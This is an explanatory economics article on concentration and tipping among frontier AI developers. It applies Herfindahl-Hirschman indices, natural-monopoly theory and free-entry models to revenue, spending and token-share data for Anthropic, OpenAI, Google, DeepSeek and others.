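# Market concentration and tipping among developers of frontier AI models

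## What do concentration, increasing returns and tipping mean in this market?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" at the leading edge. A frontier developer is a firm whose best model is at, or within a stated number of months of, the best in the world. Only one firm qualifies at any moment if that window is zero, but many more do if it is six months because, as Goldstein and Salib observe, makers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) regularly match the world's best model of six months earlier.

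Whether the group stays small, grows, or shrinks to one firm is a question for industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how costs and demand determine the number of firms in a market. Economists have long studied the same question in railways and telephone networks, and more recently in social media. The usual worry about a single seller is that it will charge too much and produce too little. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add the larger worry that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, the market for these models would be the whole economy, and whoever controlled them would hold political as well as commercial power.

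### What a frontier developer makes and sells

A developer trains a model and sells access to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a fairly typical case. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, its largest sales channel is the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. These companies pay per token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a syllable. Some companies instead sign contracts that reserve capacity at a fixed rate, and individuals pay a monthly subscription that starts at $20. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributes more than half of the company's revenue to the combination of enterprise customers and its programming tool, Claude Code.

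Training creates a model, and inference is running it to answer users. The two main stages of training are pre-training, which produces a general model from a vast body of data, and fine-tuning, which adapts that model to particular uses at much lower cost. The cost of training does not depend on how many people later use the model, but the cost of inference grows with every answer.

Economists sort such costs under three names, and the differences between them do a lot of work later on.

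Fixed cost, written F, is what a firm must spend each year to stay in the market, however little it sells. The main example here is training the next model. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, lists computing power, datasets, skilled staff and energy among the fixed costs of training. Counting F by the year makes sense because models become outdated so quickly. When Korinek and Vipra ranked the top four developers in November 2024, each had released or updated its best model within the previous three months.

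Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of output, which in this market means the chip time and electricity needed to answer one more prompt.

Sunk cost is the part of a cost that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. The cost of computing time for a finished training run is sunk. A data centre lease is also a fixed cost, but it is only partly sunk because another company might take it over.

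Anthropic appears to have a large computing cost that does not depend on sales and a much smaller one that does. In September, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company's gross margin was above 80 per cent before training costs and payments to distribution partners, which means that serving customers took less than 20 cents of each dollar of sales. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026), citing the company's share-offering documents, put its whole computing bill for the third quarter at $9.9 billion, or 58 per cent of its $17 billion revenue. If the 80 per cent margin held through that quarter, at least 38 of those 58 percentage points, or some $6.5 billion, went on something other than serving customers, presumably mostly training and research. This is a rough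 inference, because the margin figure is older than the quarter and Anthropic was by then buying a lot of expensive short-term capacity.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's sales. The simplest measure is the four-firm share, which OpenStax's *Key Terms* defines as the percentage of an industry's total sales made by its four largest firms. This share is always 100 per cent in a market with only four sellers, so it is nearly useless for frontier AI.

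The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is more informative. Two economists devised it independently, and ProMarket's *An explainer on how market concentration is measured* (2024) traces its early uses to Hirschman's work on trade patterns in 1945 and Herfindahl's on the American steel industry in 1950. To compute it, square each firm's market share in per cent and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

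For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the sum of the squared shares is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero.

An HHI of 3,000 means little on its own, so economists often convert it into an equivalent number of equal firms. If N firms have equal shares, each has 100/N per cent, and the HHI is N × (100/N)² = 10,000/N. The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* has ten equal widget makers and an index of 1,000. By the same formula, a market with an HHI of 3,000 is as concentrated as one with 10,000/3,000, or about 3.3, equal firms. The table applies this arithmetic to four markets, each with four sellers.

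| Market shares (per cent) | Four-firm share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 100 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 5,200 | 1.9 |

American antitrust agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated under their 2023 merger guidelines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. A market with N firms has an HHI of at least 10,000/N, so any market with five or fewer sellers has an HHI of at least 2,000 and counts as highly concentrated. Its sellers may still compete hard. In late 2024, for example, Korinek and Vipra cited many observers who thought the leading AI developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

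Market shares also depend on what is measured. Revenue is the usual measure, but it assigns no share to a developer that gives its model away, even if the free model limits what other developers can charge.

### Natural monopoly, and why costs alone do not settle the number of firms

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly; Goldstein and Salib say that the industry is nothing of the kind. The term has an exact meaning. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then for any split of the output between two firms

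C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (Joskow, 2007) illustrates it with the simplest case, in which a firm has a high fixed cost F and a constant marginal cost c for each extra unit. Producing q units then costs the firm C = F + cq.

To take an invented example, if F is $10 billion a year, c is $1 per unit and buyers want 20 billion units a year, one firm can supply them all for 10 + 20 = $30 billion. Two firms need 10 + 10 + 20 = $40 billion, however they divide the sales, because each has to pay for training. The market in this example is a natural monopoly, and would remain one at any level of demand.

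The number of firms the market will hold depends on the price. Suppose for simplicity that buyers want the same 20 billion units at any price up to $3. At $3, each unit leaves $2 after its marginal cost, or $40 billion across the market, which is enough to pay the fixed costs of four firms. Each firm sells 5 billion units and breaks even, with $15 billion in revenue and $15 billion in costs. If competition lowers the price to $2, only $20 billion is left for fixed costs, which is enough for two firms. If any two sellers would compete until the price fell to the marginal cost of $1, neither could recover its training costs, so a second firm has no reason to enter. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this last case with a ping-pong-ball factory that can supply the entire world, where building a second factory would ruin both owners.

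So the same costs are compatible with four firms, two or one. Joskow makes the general point that subadditive costs do not by themselves imply that a single firm will emerge. Subadditivity concerns how many sellers would be cheapest, but people often mistake it for a prediction of how many there will be. In the example, the four-firm market costs $60 billion to run when $30 billion would do. That is wasteful in a narrow sense, but nothing forces the surplus firms out as long as the price stays at $3.

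Sunk costs also matter. Joskow describes the theory of contestable markets, which assumes that a firm can enter and leave without losing any of its fixed cost. A lone seller in the example could then charge no more than its average cost of $1.50, and so would earn no monopoly profit, because a rival would enter and undercut any higher price. Training a frontier model is very far from meeting this assumption. An entrant has to spend most of the money before it sells anything, and the incumbent can cut its price afterwards.

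The condition can also fail if a firm's costs rise steeply enough as it grows. Joskow's example is a firm whose cost of producing q units is C = 1 + q². One firm producing the whole output Q spends 1 + Q², while two firms producing half each spend a total of 2 + Q²/2, so two firms are cheaper once Q exceeds √2, about 1.41. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence of such rising costs. It bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments at well above the price it pays under multi-year contracts. But the definition of natural monopoly concerns long-run costs, after a firm has had time to arrange its supplies, and Anthropic says it can replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

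### Forms of increasing returns

Increasing returns means any mechanism by which being larger or ahead makes a firm cheaper, better or more attractive. Six forms appear in the literature on AI.

- Economies of scale: the average cost of an answer falls as sales grow, because the training bill is spread over more of them.
- Economies of scope: one general model can check computer code and plan a holiday at lower total cost than two specialised models from separate firms.
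- Network effects: a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a social network does.
- Data feedback: users' interactions with a model become training data, which improves the model and draws in more users.
- User inertia: customers stay with the supplier they have, out of habit or because switching is a nuisance, even when a rival is somewhat better.
- AI that speeds up AI research: a developer with better models inside the company builds the next generation faster, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop.

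These effects vary in strength in frontier AI. Korinek and Vipra consider economies of scale and scope very large, but network effects much smaller than on digital platforms, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. The research loop is the hardest to assess from outside, but developers take it seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-offering prospectus, concludes that "closing the loop" is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

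### Few firms, a tipped market and a temporary lead

People who say that AI is "becoming a monopoly" may have any of three quite different situations in mind.

A market may have few firms simply because entry is costly, as in the four-firm example above. Such a market gives the leading firm no advantage over the others, so the ranking can change every few months while the number of firms stays the same. A larger market or cheaper training would let more firms enter.

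Tipping occurs when a small lead reinforces itself until one firm dominates the market. Suppose two firms have 52.5 and 47.5 per cent of sales, and the five-point gap between them is multiplied by 1.5 each year. After five years the gap is 38 points, and the shares are about 69 and 31 per cent. If the gap is instead multiplied by 0.7 each year, it is less than one point after five years. Tipping requires a multiple above one, so increasing returns cause it only if they are strong enough to enlarge the lead. User inertia alone does not cause tipping, because it preserves a lead without enlarging it. Cheaper training would do little to reopen a market that had tipped through data feedback, because a newcomer would still lack the users. A tipped market can still tip again, however. Goldstein and Salib recall how quickly MySpace collapsed once Facebook arrived.

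Finally, one firm may be ahead only for a while. A single year's market shares cannot distinguish this from tipping, as an HHI of 5,200 is consistent with either. The difference is whether rivals catch up, and the early history of the industry shows how easy that is to misjudge. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, and by the end of that year products built on it, OpenAI's own and Microsoft's, accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra report, sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI's lead in users and revenue had outlasted its lead in quality, as one would expect if there was inertia.

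According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic had "pole position" in June 2026, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but its lead "could be fleeting" with Google planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. By late October, Mowshowitz was describing Anthropic's third quarter as a rough patch in which its models had lost ground in practical quality and the company had struggled relative to OpenAI and others. Its revenue still rose 45 per cent that quarter.

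## How concentrated is frontier AI development today?

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI had $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If they were the only sellers of frontier AI, Anthropic would have 63 per cent of the market and the HHI would be about 5,300, the same as in a market of 1.9 equal firms. Other companies also sell it, so measured concentration depends heavily on which of them one includes and what one counts. DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of very cheap open-weight models, ranks first by the amount of text its models process on one large platform for software developers.

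### Revenue

Even the comparison between the two largest firms is rough. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts all sales that cloud companies make on its behalf as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these channels. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, but the accounting difference would have to be worth $7 billion a quarter to explain the whole gap, which seems like a lot.

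Google is a bigger problem for this estimate because, as Pejic (2026) notes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, it sells much of its enterprise AI as part of Google Workspace and Google Cloud, which makes it hard to say what its Gemini models earn. If they earned $5 billion in the quarter, Anthropic's share would be 53 per cent and the HHI about 4,000. At $10 billion, the HHI would be about 3,600.

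Anthropic's lead is also recent. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, 13 times the figure for the same months of 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That makes the 2025 figure about $2.6 billion. OpenAI was ahead then, with revenue of roughly $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone, based on the growth rate reported by 金融界.

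### What businesses and consumers buy

The most widely quoted market shares come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Its yearly report on enterprise AI, *2026* (2026), puts Anthropic's share of business spending on API access to models at 55 per cent, OpenAI's at 31 per cent and Google's at 9 per cent. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 4,100, equivalent to a market of about 2.5 equal-sized firms.

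Menlo, which invests in Anthropic, published the report in the same month as Anthropic's share offering. The report draws on the polling firm Morning Consult's September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. A survey of that size can probably show which suppliers companies use, but it is a weaker basis for estimating each supplier's share of tens of billions of dollars in spending, since a few very large customers could shift the totals.

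A survey by another venture firm, a16z, puts OpenAI first instead. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives it about 56 per cent of enterprise "wallet share". That survey is older, as its respondents were still looking ahead to 2026, but its age explains little of the difference, because Menlo's own figure for OpenAI in 2025 was 27 per cent. More likely, the two firms measured different things. Wallet share presumably includes the ChatGPT subscriptions that companies buy for their staff, while Menlo's figure covers only the API.

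a16z also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies, of which around 85 per cent used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic. The two figures add up to about 140 per cent, so at least 40 per cent of the companies must have used both. Economists call this multihoming: using several competing suppliers at once. Where it is common, a count of customers can make two rivals look dominant at the same time, and only spending shows which of them gets most of the business.

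Programming tools are a narrower market. Businesses now spend $34 billion a year on them, and two companies receive 70 per cent of that spending, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). One of the two has more than half of the market, so the HHI is at least 2,900.

A developer's market share is much smaller when the market is defined more broadly. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four well-known estimates of enterprise AI revenue or spending in 2025. Menlo estimated $37 billion for generative AI in American companies, while the research firm Gartner estimated $1,478 billion for all AI spending worldwide. A developer that sold $10 billion that year would have had 27 per cent of the market by Menlo's estimate and 0.7 per cent by Gartner's.

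Consumer use is harder to measure. Revenue excludes people who use free versions, and anyone counting users would have to decide whether someone who reads an AI-written answer above their search results is a user of Google's Gemini. 金融界 reports that about half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, which would be about $5 billion in the third quarter. Pejic considers ChatGPT still dominant among consumers but sees its lead "shrinking dramatically", because Google can offer people Gemini through its search engine and phones.

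### Tokens and capability

OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single account. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. In the week of 23 November, open-weight models processed 78 per cent of the tokens. Closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can run, still received nearly three-quarters of the money spent.

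Price explains the difference. Zhang (2026), in *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户*, reports from the same data that DeepSeek's most popular model costs about $0.02 per million tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about $0.59. In the software-writing category, the DeepSeek model handled 33 per cent of the tokens in October and November, while Opus 5.5 handled 3.5 per cent but accounted for 27 per cent of the spending.

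According to Zhang, DeepSeek had 65 per cent of open-weight tokens in November, which comes to about half of all tokens on the platform. That share alone adds nearly 2,600 points to the HHI, so the market is also highly concentrated when measured in tokens, but around a different firm.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They chose a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models, and many have good reason to look for low prices because they run agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish one task. In Menlo's survey of American businesses, open-weight models accounted for only 19 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of spending. News reports sometimes present OpenRouter's figures as figures for the whole market. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) described 172 trillion tokens as the amount that AI models worldwide processed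 in one October week, but the number came from OpenRouter.

Capability isn't divided into shares, so we can't calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index for it, but we can count the developers close to the top. In Korinek and Vipra's ranking from November 2024, users comparing two answers would have preferred the best OpenAI model to the fourth-placed developer's model only 57.7 per cent of the time. In the summer or early autumn of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57 on a widely used index of model ability, against 61 for the leader, Claude Opus 5, according to NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. Kimi K3 ranked fourth among models, so Moonshot ranked fourth or higher among developers.

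Ranking near the top of that index does not bring a model much usage. Zhang reports that only two of the ten highest-ranked models in November, both Anthropic's, had more than 1 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens.

The table lists the market definitions for which an HHI can be calculated. When a source gives shares for only some sellers, the HHI is a range or a minimum.

| Boundary | Leader | Leader's share (per cent) | HHI |
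|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI only, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | 63 | 5,300 |
| The same, with an assumed $10 billion for Google | Anthropic | 46 | 3,600 |
| Business API spending, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic | 55 | 4,100 |
| Programming spending on OpenRouter, November 2026 (Zhang) | Anthropic | 39 | 1,900 to 3,400 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, November 2026 (OpenRouter and Zhang) | DeepSeek | 51 | at least 2,600 |

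All five are above the American agencies' line of 1,800. The equivalent number of equal firms runs from about two to about five.

### Has concentration risen or fallen since 2023?

Korinek and Vipra report that 69 per cent of generative AI spending at the end of 2023 went to two companies, with 39 per cent going to OpenAI and 30 per cent to Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models. Google was second among model developers with 7 per cent. OpenAI and Microsoft contribute about 2,400 points to the HHI if they are counted as separate sellers, and about 4,800 if they are counted as one supplier of models. Counting them as one supplier seems better for a study of developers, although Microsoft had many of the customers.

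*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of what developers charge per token, reports that the HHI fell by 54 per cent, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months.

It is hard to know how much weight to give Du's estimates. Du collected prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, training costs from the research group Epoch AI, and 62 historical prices from developers' pages and industry reports, but no data on how much each developer sold. Du acknowledges that the market shares are "proxy-based" for lack of sales data, but never names the proxies. The shares are consistent with the published HHI, so the arithmetic is probably right, but nobody can check the inputs.

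Du describes the market as "moderately concentrated" from early 2025 onwards, but uses the 2,500 threshold from the agencies' 2010 guidelines. Under the 1,800 threshold now in force, the market is highly concentrated throughout Du's series. This weakens Du's suggestion that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent.

Menlo's successive reports allow a comparison over a longer period. Willison (2024) quotes the shares for 2023 and 2024, and National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) gives those for mid-2025.

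| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic and OpenAI together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 50 | not given | 62 |
| 2024 | 24 | 34 | not given | 58 |
| Mid-2025 | 32 | 25 | 20 | 57 |
| 2025, in the 2026 report | 40 | 27 | 21 | 67 |
| September 2026 | 55 | 31 | 9 | 86 |

The mid-2025 report measures usage and the 2026 report measures spending, so small changes between them mean little, but the rise in the last row is large. Menlo's shares give an HHI of between 2,100 and 2,300 in mid-2025 and about 4,100 in September 2026. Du's series stops in early 2026, before most of the increase. If both are roughly right, concentration fell for two years as rivals caught up with GPT-4, and has since risen most of the way back to its earlier level, with Anthropic replacing OpenAI as the leader.

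### Who has entered, left and led

xAI was the quickest newcomer among the sixteen developers that had overtaken GPT-4 by late 2024. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three developers' models, according to Korinek and Vipra. They take this as a sign of how open the market is to anyone willing to spend enough. Du reports that DeepSeek undercut OpenAI on price, charging $0.14 per million input tokens in May 2024, when OpenAI's new GPT-4o cost $5.

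Several smaller developers left the frontier market during 2024 when larger companies hired their teams. In March, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". Each removed a team that might have trained a competing model, but the companies did not go bankrupt or merge in the conventional way, so a list of company names would not show these exits.

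Other developers have stayed in the market but lost most of their customers. Meta's Llama models had 9 per cent of enterprise usage in Menlo's mid-2025 figures. 岳 reports that by September 2026 they had 7 per cent of what American businesses spent on open-weight models, which made up only 4 per cent of all model spending. Llama's share of all model spending was therefore about 0.3 per cent. On OpenRouter, Llama once had a third of open-weight tokens and now has less than 0.1 per cent. xAI declined just as abruptly there. Its Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model on the platform in the first week of December 2025, but a year later no Grok model was in the weekly top ten of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Pejic, who lists Grok under SpaceX, says it lacks clout in the market.

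Even so, companies have continued to enter the market. Pejic wrote on 4 December 2026 that Amazon works heavily with other companies' models. Three days later, OpenRouter listed a new model called Amazon Ergo, which had processed 2.5 trillion tokens in its first week. The weekly top ten also included models from Tencent and Nvidia, large companies that make most of their money from other businesses. These companies have mostly entered the market for cheap tokens, and it is not clear that any of them is a frontier developer under a strict definition.

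The technical lead changed hands several times in 2024. Anthropic briefly held first place on the main public leaderboard in March, and Google DeepMind took it from OpenAI in early August. OpenAI repeatedly regained the top spot by releasing an update soon after losing it. Leadership among open-weight models has been no steadier. According to the venture capitalist Tunguz, MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi overtook DeepSeek in late 2025 and early 2026. DeepSeek's share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter had fallen to 17 per cent by March 2026, before a series of cheap models raised it to 65 per cent in November.

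### Are two firms pulling away?

Pejic argues that the future of language models is now "a de facto two-horse race" between Anthropic and Google. He thinks frontier models need enormous amounts of capital, and that the stock market has given Anthropic a source of money that OpenAI lacks. Google has its own chips, cloud, models and ways of reaching users. OpenAI is still losing a lot of money and would have to sell shares at a poor price.

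Menlo's figures support the idea of two leading firms, but those firms are Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's share of API spending more than halved in a year. Pejic replies that most of Google's enterprise sales show up elsewhere, which is fair but doesn't explain why its API share fell. The disagreement matters because Pejic is forecasting who can raise money, while Menlo's figures measure what customers bought.

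There is decent evidence that spending on AI is becoming more concentrated among the largest developers. According to Menlo Ventures, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 69 per cent of enterprise spending on deployed AI in September 2026, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. This measure is broader than API spending and includes applications built on the models. Total spending grew more than fivefold over the same year, so smaller sellers' combined revenue grew even though their share fell.

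It is less clear that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI. The gap between them in enterprise spending is widening, as Pejic writes, both in dollars and in Menlo's market share figures, where it grew from 13 percentage points to 24. But total revenue in the most recent quarter does not show Anthropic pulling away. Its 45 per cent growth implies revenue of about $11.7 billion in the second quarter, when OpenAI had $6.7 billion. Measured as a share of the two firms' combined revenue, Anthropic's lead went from about 27 percentage points to 26. That lead would be growing if the market were tipping, though one quarter is weak evidence and the firms' bookkeeping differs.

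OpenRouter's data are stronger evidence that the field is open. Zhang reports that among the four main closed developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI), Anthropic had a 68 per cent share in June. By September OpenAI had nearly caught up, with 39 per cent to Anthropic's 40. Anthropic recovered to 52 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5, but in November Google rose from 19 to 34 per cent within two weeks of releasing Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's share of spending on programming fell from 76 per cent in January to 39 per cent in November, while Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek together reached 34 per cent, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. Models less than three months old received 84 per cent of November's tokens.

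These customers can switch most easily, so the swings overstate how quickly the whole market moves, but they do show how buyers behave when switching is very easy. Menlo's survey closed on 26 September, before Opus 5.5's recovery and Google's November release, so another survey is needed to tell whether larger companies have followed.

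## How many firms can a market of a given size support?

The number of developers a market can support depends on whether each has enough revenue left after its running costs to cover its fixed cost, F. Current market shares don't show this number. Economists usually work it out with a model of free entry, in which any firm willing to pay F may enter, and firms keep entering until one more could not earn F back. The model's inputs are F, the market size S (the total yearly revenue of all firms), and an assumption about how far prices fall as firms enter.

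### From market size to number of firms

The standard textbook assumption is Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as fixed, and the price settles at the level where all the output sells. For an AI developer, output could be the number of tokens it has the chips to serve.

Suppose buyers spend a fixed total of S whatever the price. If the firms together produce Q units, the price is S/Q. A firm that produces q of those units, at a marginal cost of c each, earns the following before fixed cost:

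qS/Q − cq

One more unit adds to the firm's sales but also lowers the price of all its other units. The firm stops expanding when the net gain in revenue has fallen to c, which happens when

S(Q − q)/Q² = c

With N equal firms, Q is Nq. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by q gives each firm's total running cost:

cq = S(N − 1)/N²

Each firm's revenue is S/N and its variable cost is S(N − 1)/N², so it has S/N² left to pay its fixed cost. This amount falls with the square of N because the firm's share of sales and its margin, the part of each dollar of sales left after marginal cost, are both 1/N, and entry reduces both.

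Firms enter as long as S/N² is at least F. The number of firms is therefore

N = √(S/F), rounded down.

If S is $100 billion and F is $10 billion, √(S/F) is about 3.2, so the market can support three firms. Each takes in $33.3 billion, spends $22.2 billion on running its models and has $11.1 billion left, slightly more than the $10 billion it needs to pay for training. With a fourth firm, each would have $100 billion/16, or $6.25 billion, left after running costs, and all four would lose money. S would have to be at least 16F, or $160 billion, to support four firms.

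| Firms | Market size needed | With F = $10 billion | Margin (per cent of price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4F | $40 billion | 50 |
| 3 | 9F | $90 billion | 33 |
| 4 | 16F | $160 billion | 25 |
| 5 | 25F | $250 billion | 20 |
| 10 | 100F | $1,000 billion | 10 |

The assumption of fixed spending is unrealistic, and it is absurd for a single firm, which could collect all of S by selling one token. But the square-root relationship does not depend on that assumption. *Static Entry Models* (Collard-Wexler, 2007) uses a straight-line demand curve instead, so buyers purchase less as the price rises. There, quadrupling the number of buyers doubles N + 1, which is nearly the same as doubling N once there are several firms.

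### Why tougher pricing leaves fewer firms

The assumption about pricing matters much more. If the margin is m, each of N equal firms has mS/N to pay its fixed cost F, and the market can support mS/F firms. In the Cournot model m is 1/N, but other kinds of competition give very different margins.

Under Bertrand competition, firms set prices rather than quantities. If their products are identical, as in the ping-pong-ball factory example, two firms would undercut each other until their margins were zero, so the market supports only one firm, however large S is.

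Products that differ soften this. The standard model is Salop's circle, named after the economist Steven Salop. Buyers' tastes lie around a circle, N firms sit at equal distances along it, and a buyer loses more value the further a product is from their own taste. Let t be the loss, in dollars per unit, from a product a full circle away. If a firm charges p₁ and its neighbours charge p, a buyer at distance x from the firm is indifferent when

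p₁ + tx = p + t(1/N − x)

The firm serves everyone up to that distance on both sides, a fraction 2x = 1/N + (p − p₁)/t of the circle. If it raises its price slightly, it therefore loses only the buyers near the boundary. Its most profitable price, when all firms charge the same, is c + t/N. If buyers want L units in total, each firm earns tL/N² before fixed cost, which equals the fixed cost F when N = √(tL/F).

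Suppose buyers purchase L = 50 billion units, each unit costs c = $1 to produce, and each firm has a fixed cost of F = $10 billion. If t, the strength of buyers' preferences between products, is 50 cents, the products are nearly interchangeable and the market supports one firm. If t is $3, the market supports three firms, which charge $2 per unit. If t is $6, it supports five firms, which charge $2.20.

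Tacit collusion lets a market support still more firms. Firms collude tacitly when, without any agreement, each keeps its price high because it expects the others to match any cut. The margin then stays at the monopoly level even as firms enter. If that margin is 60 per cent, a $100 billion market leaves $60 billion for fixed costs, which supports six firms.

| Pricing, with S of about $100 billion and F of $10 billion | Firms | HHI |
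|---|---|---|
| Bertrand, identical products | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cournot | 3 | 3,333 |
| Salop's circle, t = $6 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Tacit collusion at a 60 per cent margin | 6 | 1,667 |

Collard-Wexler credits the economist John Sutton with pointing out that the Bertrand market has only one firm because competition would be so fierce if a second entered, even though the HHI would rank it as the least competitive. The lone firm can charge a monopoly price, so buyers do not benefit from the threat of competition. They pay the same price under tacit collusion, where six firms each pay for training. Prices are lower in the middle of the table.

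Frontier AI's place in the table has probably changed. In late 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought that competition between the leading developers was close to Bertrand. By September 2026 Anthropic's reported gross margin was above 80 per cent. In the Cournot model with fixed spending, a firm's margin equals its market share, and Anthropic's share of business API spending was 55 per cent. Its actual margin seems higher, which suggests that price competition is now weaker than in either model. This inference is tentative because the 80 per cent figure leaves out payments to distribution partners.

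The model also implies a drawback to one of Korinek and Vipra's policy ideas, common API standards that would make it easier for businesses to switch between AI models. Easier switching should lower prices among the existing developers, but it would also cut the margin that pays for training, so the market might support fewer of them.

### Evidence from small towns

Researchers can test the model wherever they can count firms in many separate markets of different sizes. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, did this with 202 isolated towns, mostly county seats in the western United States. Each was at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people and at least 100 miles from the nearest city of 100,000. They counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in each town using telephone books and trade lists, and visited some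 of the towns to check the counts. They had no data on these firms' costs, but their main estimates didn't require any.

Their central idea is the entry threshold, the population a market needs to support a given number of firms. Bresnahan and Reiss (1988) defined the monopoly threshold as the population below which a market has no firms and above which it has at least one. The duopoly threshold is the population at which a second firm just covers its fixed costs, and so on. Dividing the threshold for N firms by N gives the number of customers each firm needs, which equals the fixed cost F divided by the profit per customer before fixed cost. If F is the same and each firm needs more customers when there are three firms than when there are two, profit per customer must be lower with three.

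In their example, a monopolist needs 2,000 customers to survive and a firm in a fully competitive market needs 4,000. Four firms would therefore need a town of 8,000 customers if they behaved as a cartel and 16,000 if they competed fully. The closer the actual minimum is to 16,000, the harder the four firms are competing.

Bresnahan and Reiss estimated that a town needs about 500 people to support its first tire dealer or druggist, and 700 to 900 to support its first doctor or dentist. The table shows how the number of customers needed per firm rises with each entrant, assuming all firms in a trade have the same fixed cost. The last row gives the corresponding ratios for N = √(S/F), where the market size needed per firm is NF.

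| Trade | Second firm | Third firm | Fourth firm | Fifth firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Dentists | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Druggists | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Plumbers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Tire dealers | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Cournot formula | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.25 |

For every trade except plumbers, statistical tests rejected the assumption that firms have equal fixed costs. When the estimates allow later entrants to have higher costs, the first ratio is larger, close to 2 for doctors, but the later ones barely change. *Entry*, a set of lecture slides by Ellison, reports that on those estimates profit per customer drops by 40 to 50 per cent when a second firm enters, except among plumbers.

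Most of the effect of entry therefore comes with the second and third firms, much sooner than in the Cournot formula. If the number of customers needed per firm stays about the same from the third firm onwards, the number of firms grows in proportion to the size of the market, not its square root. With F at $10 billion, the formula implies that three firms need a market of $90 billion and six need $360 billion. If AI followed the pattern of the towns, six would need only about $180 billion.

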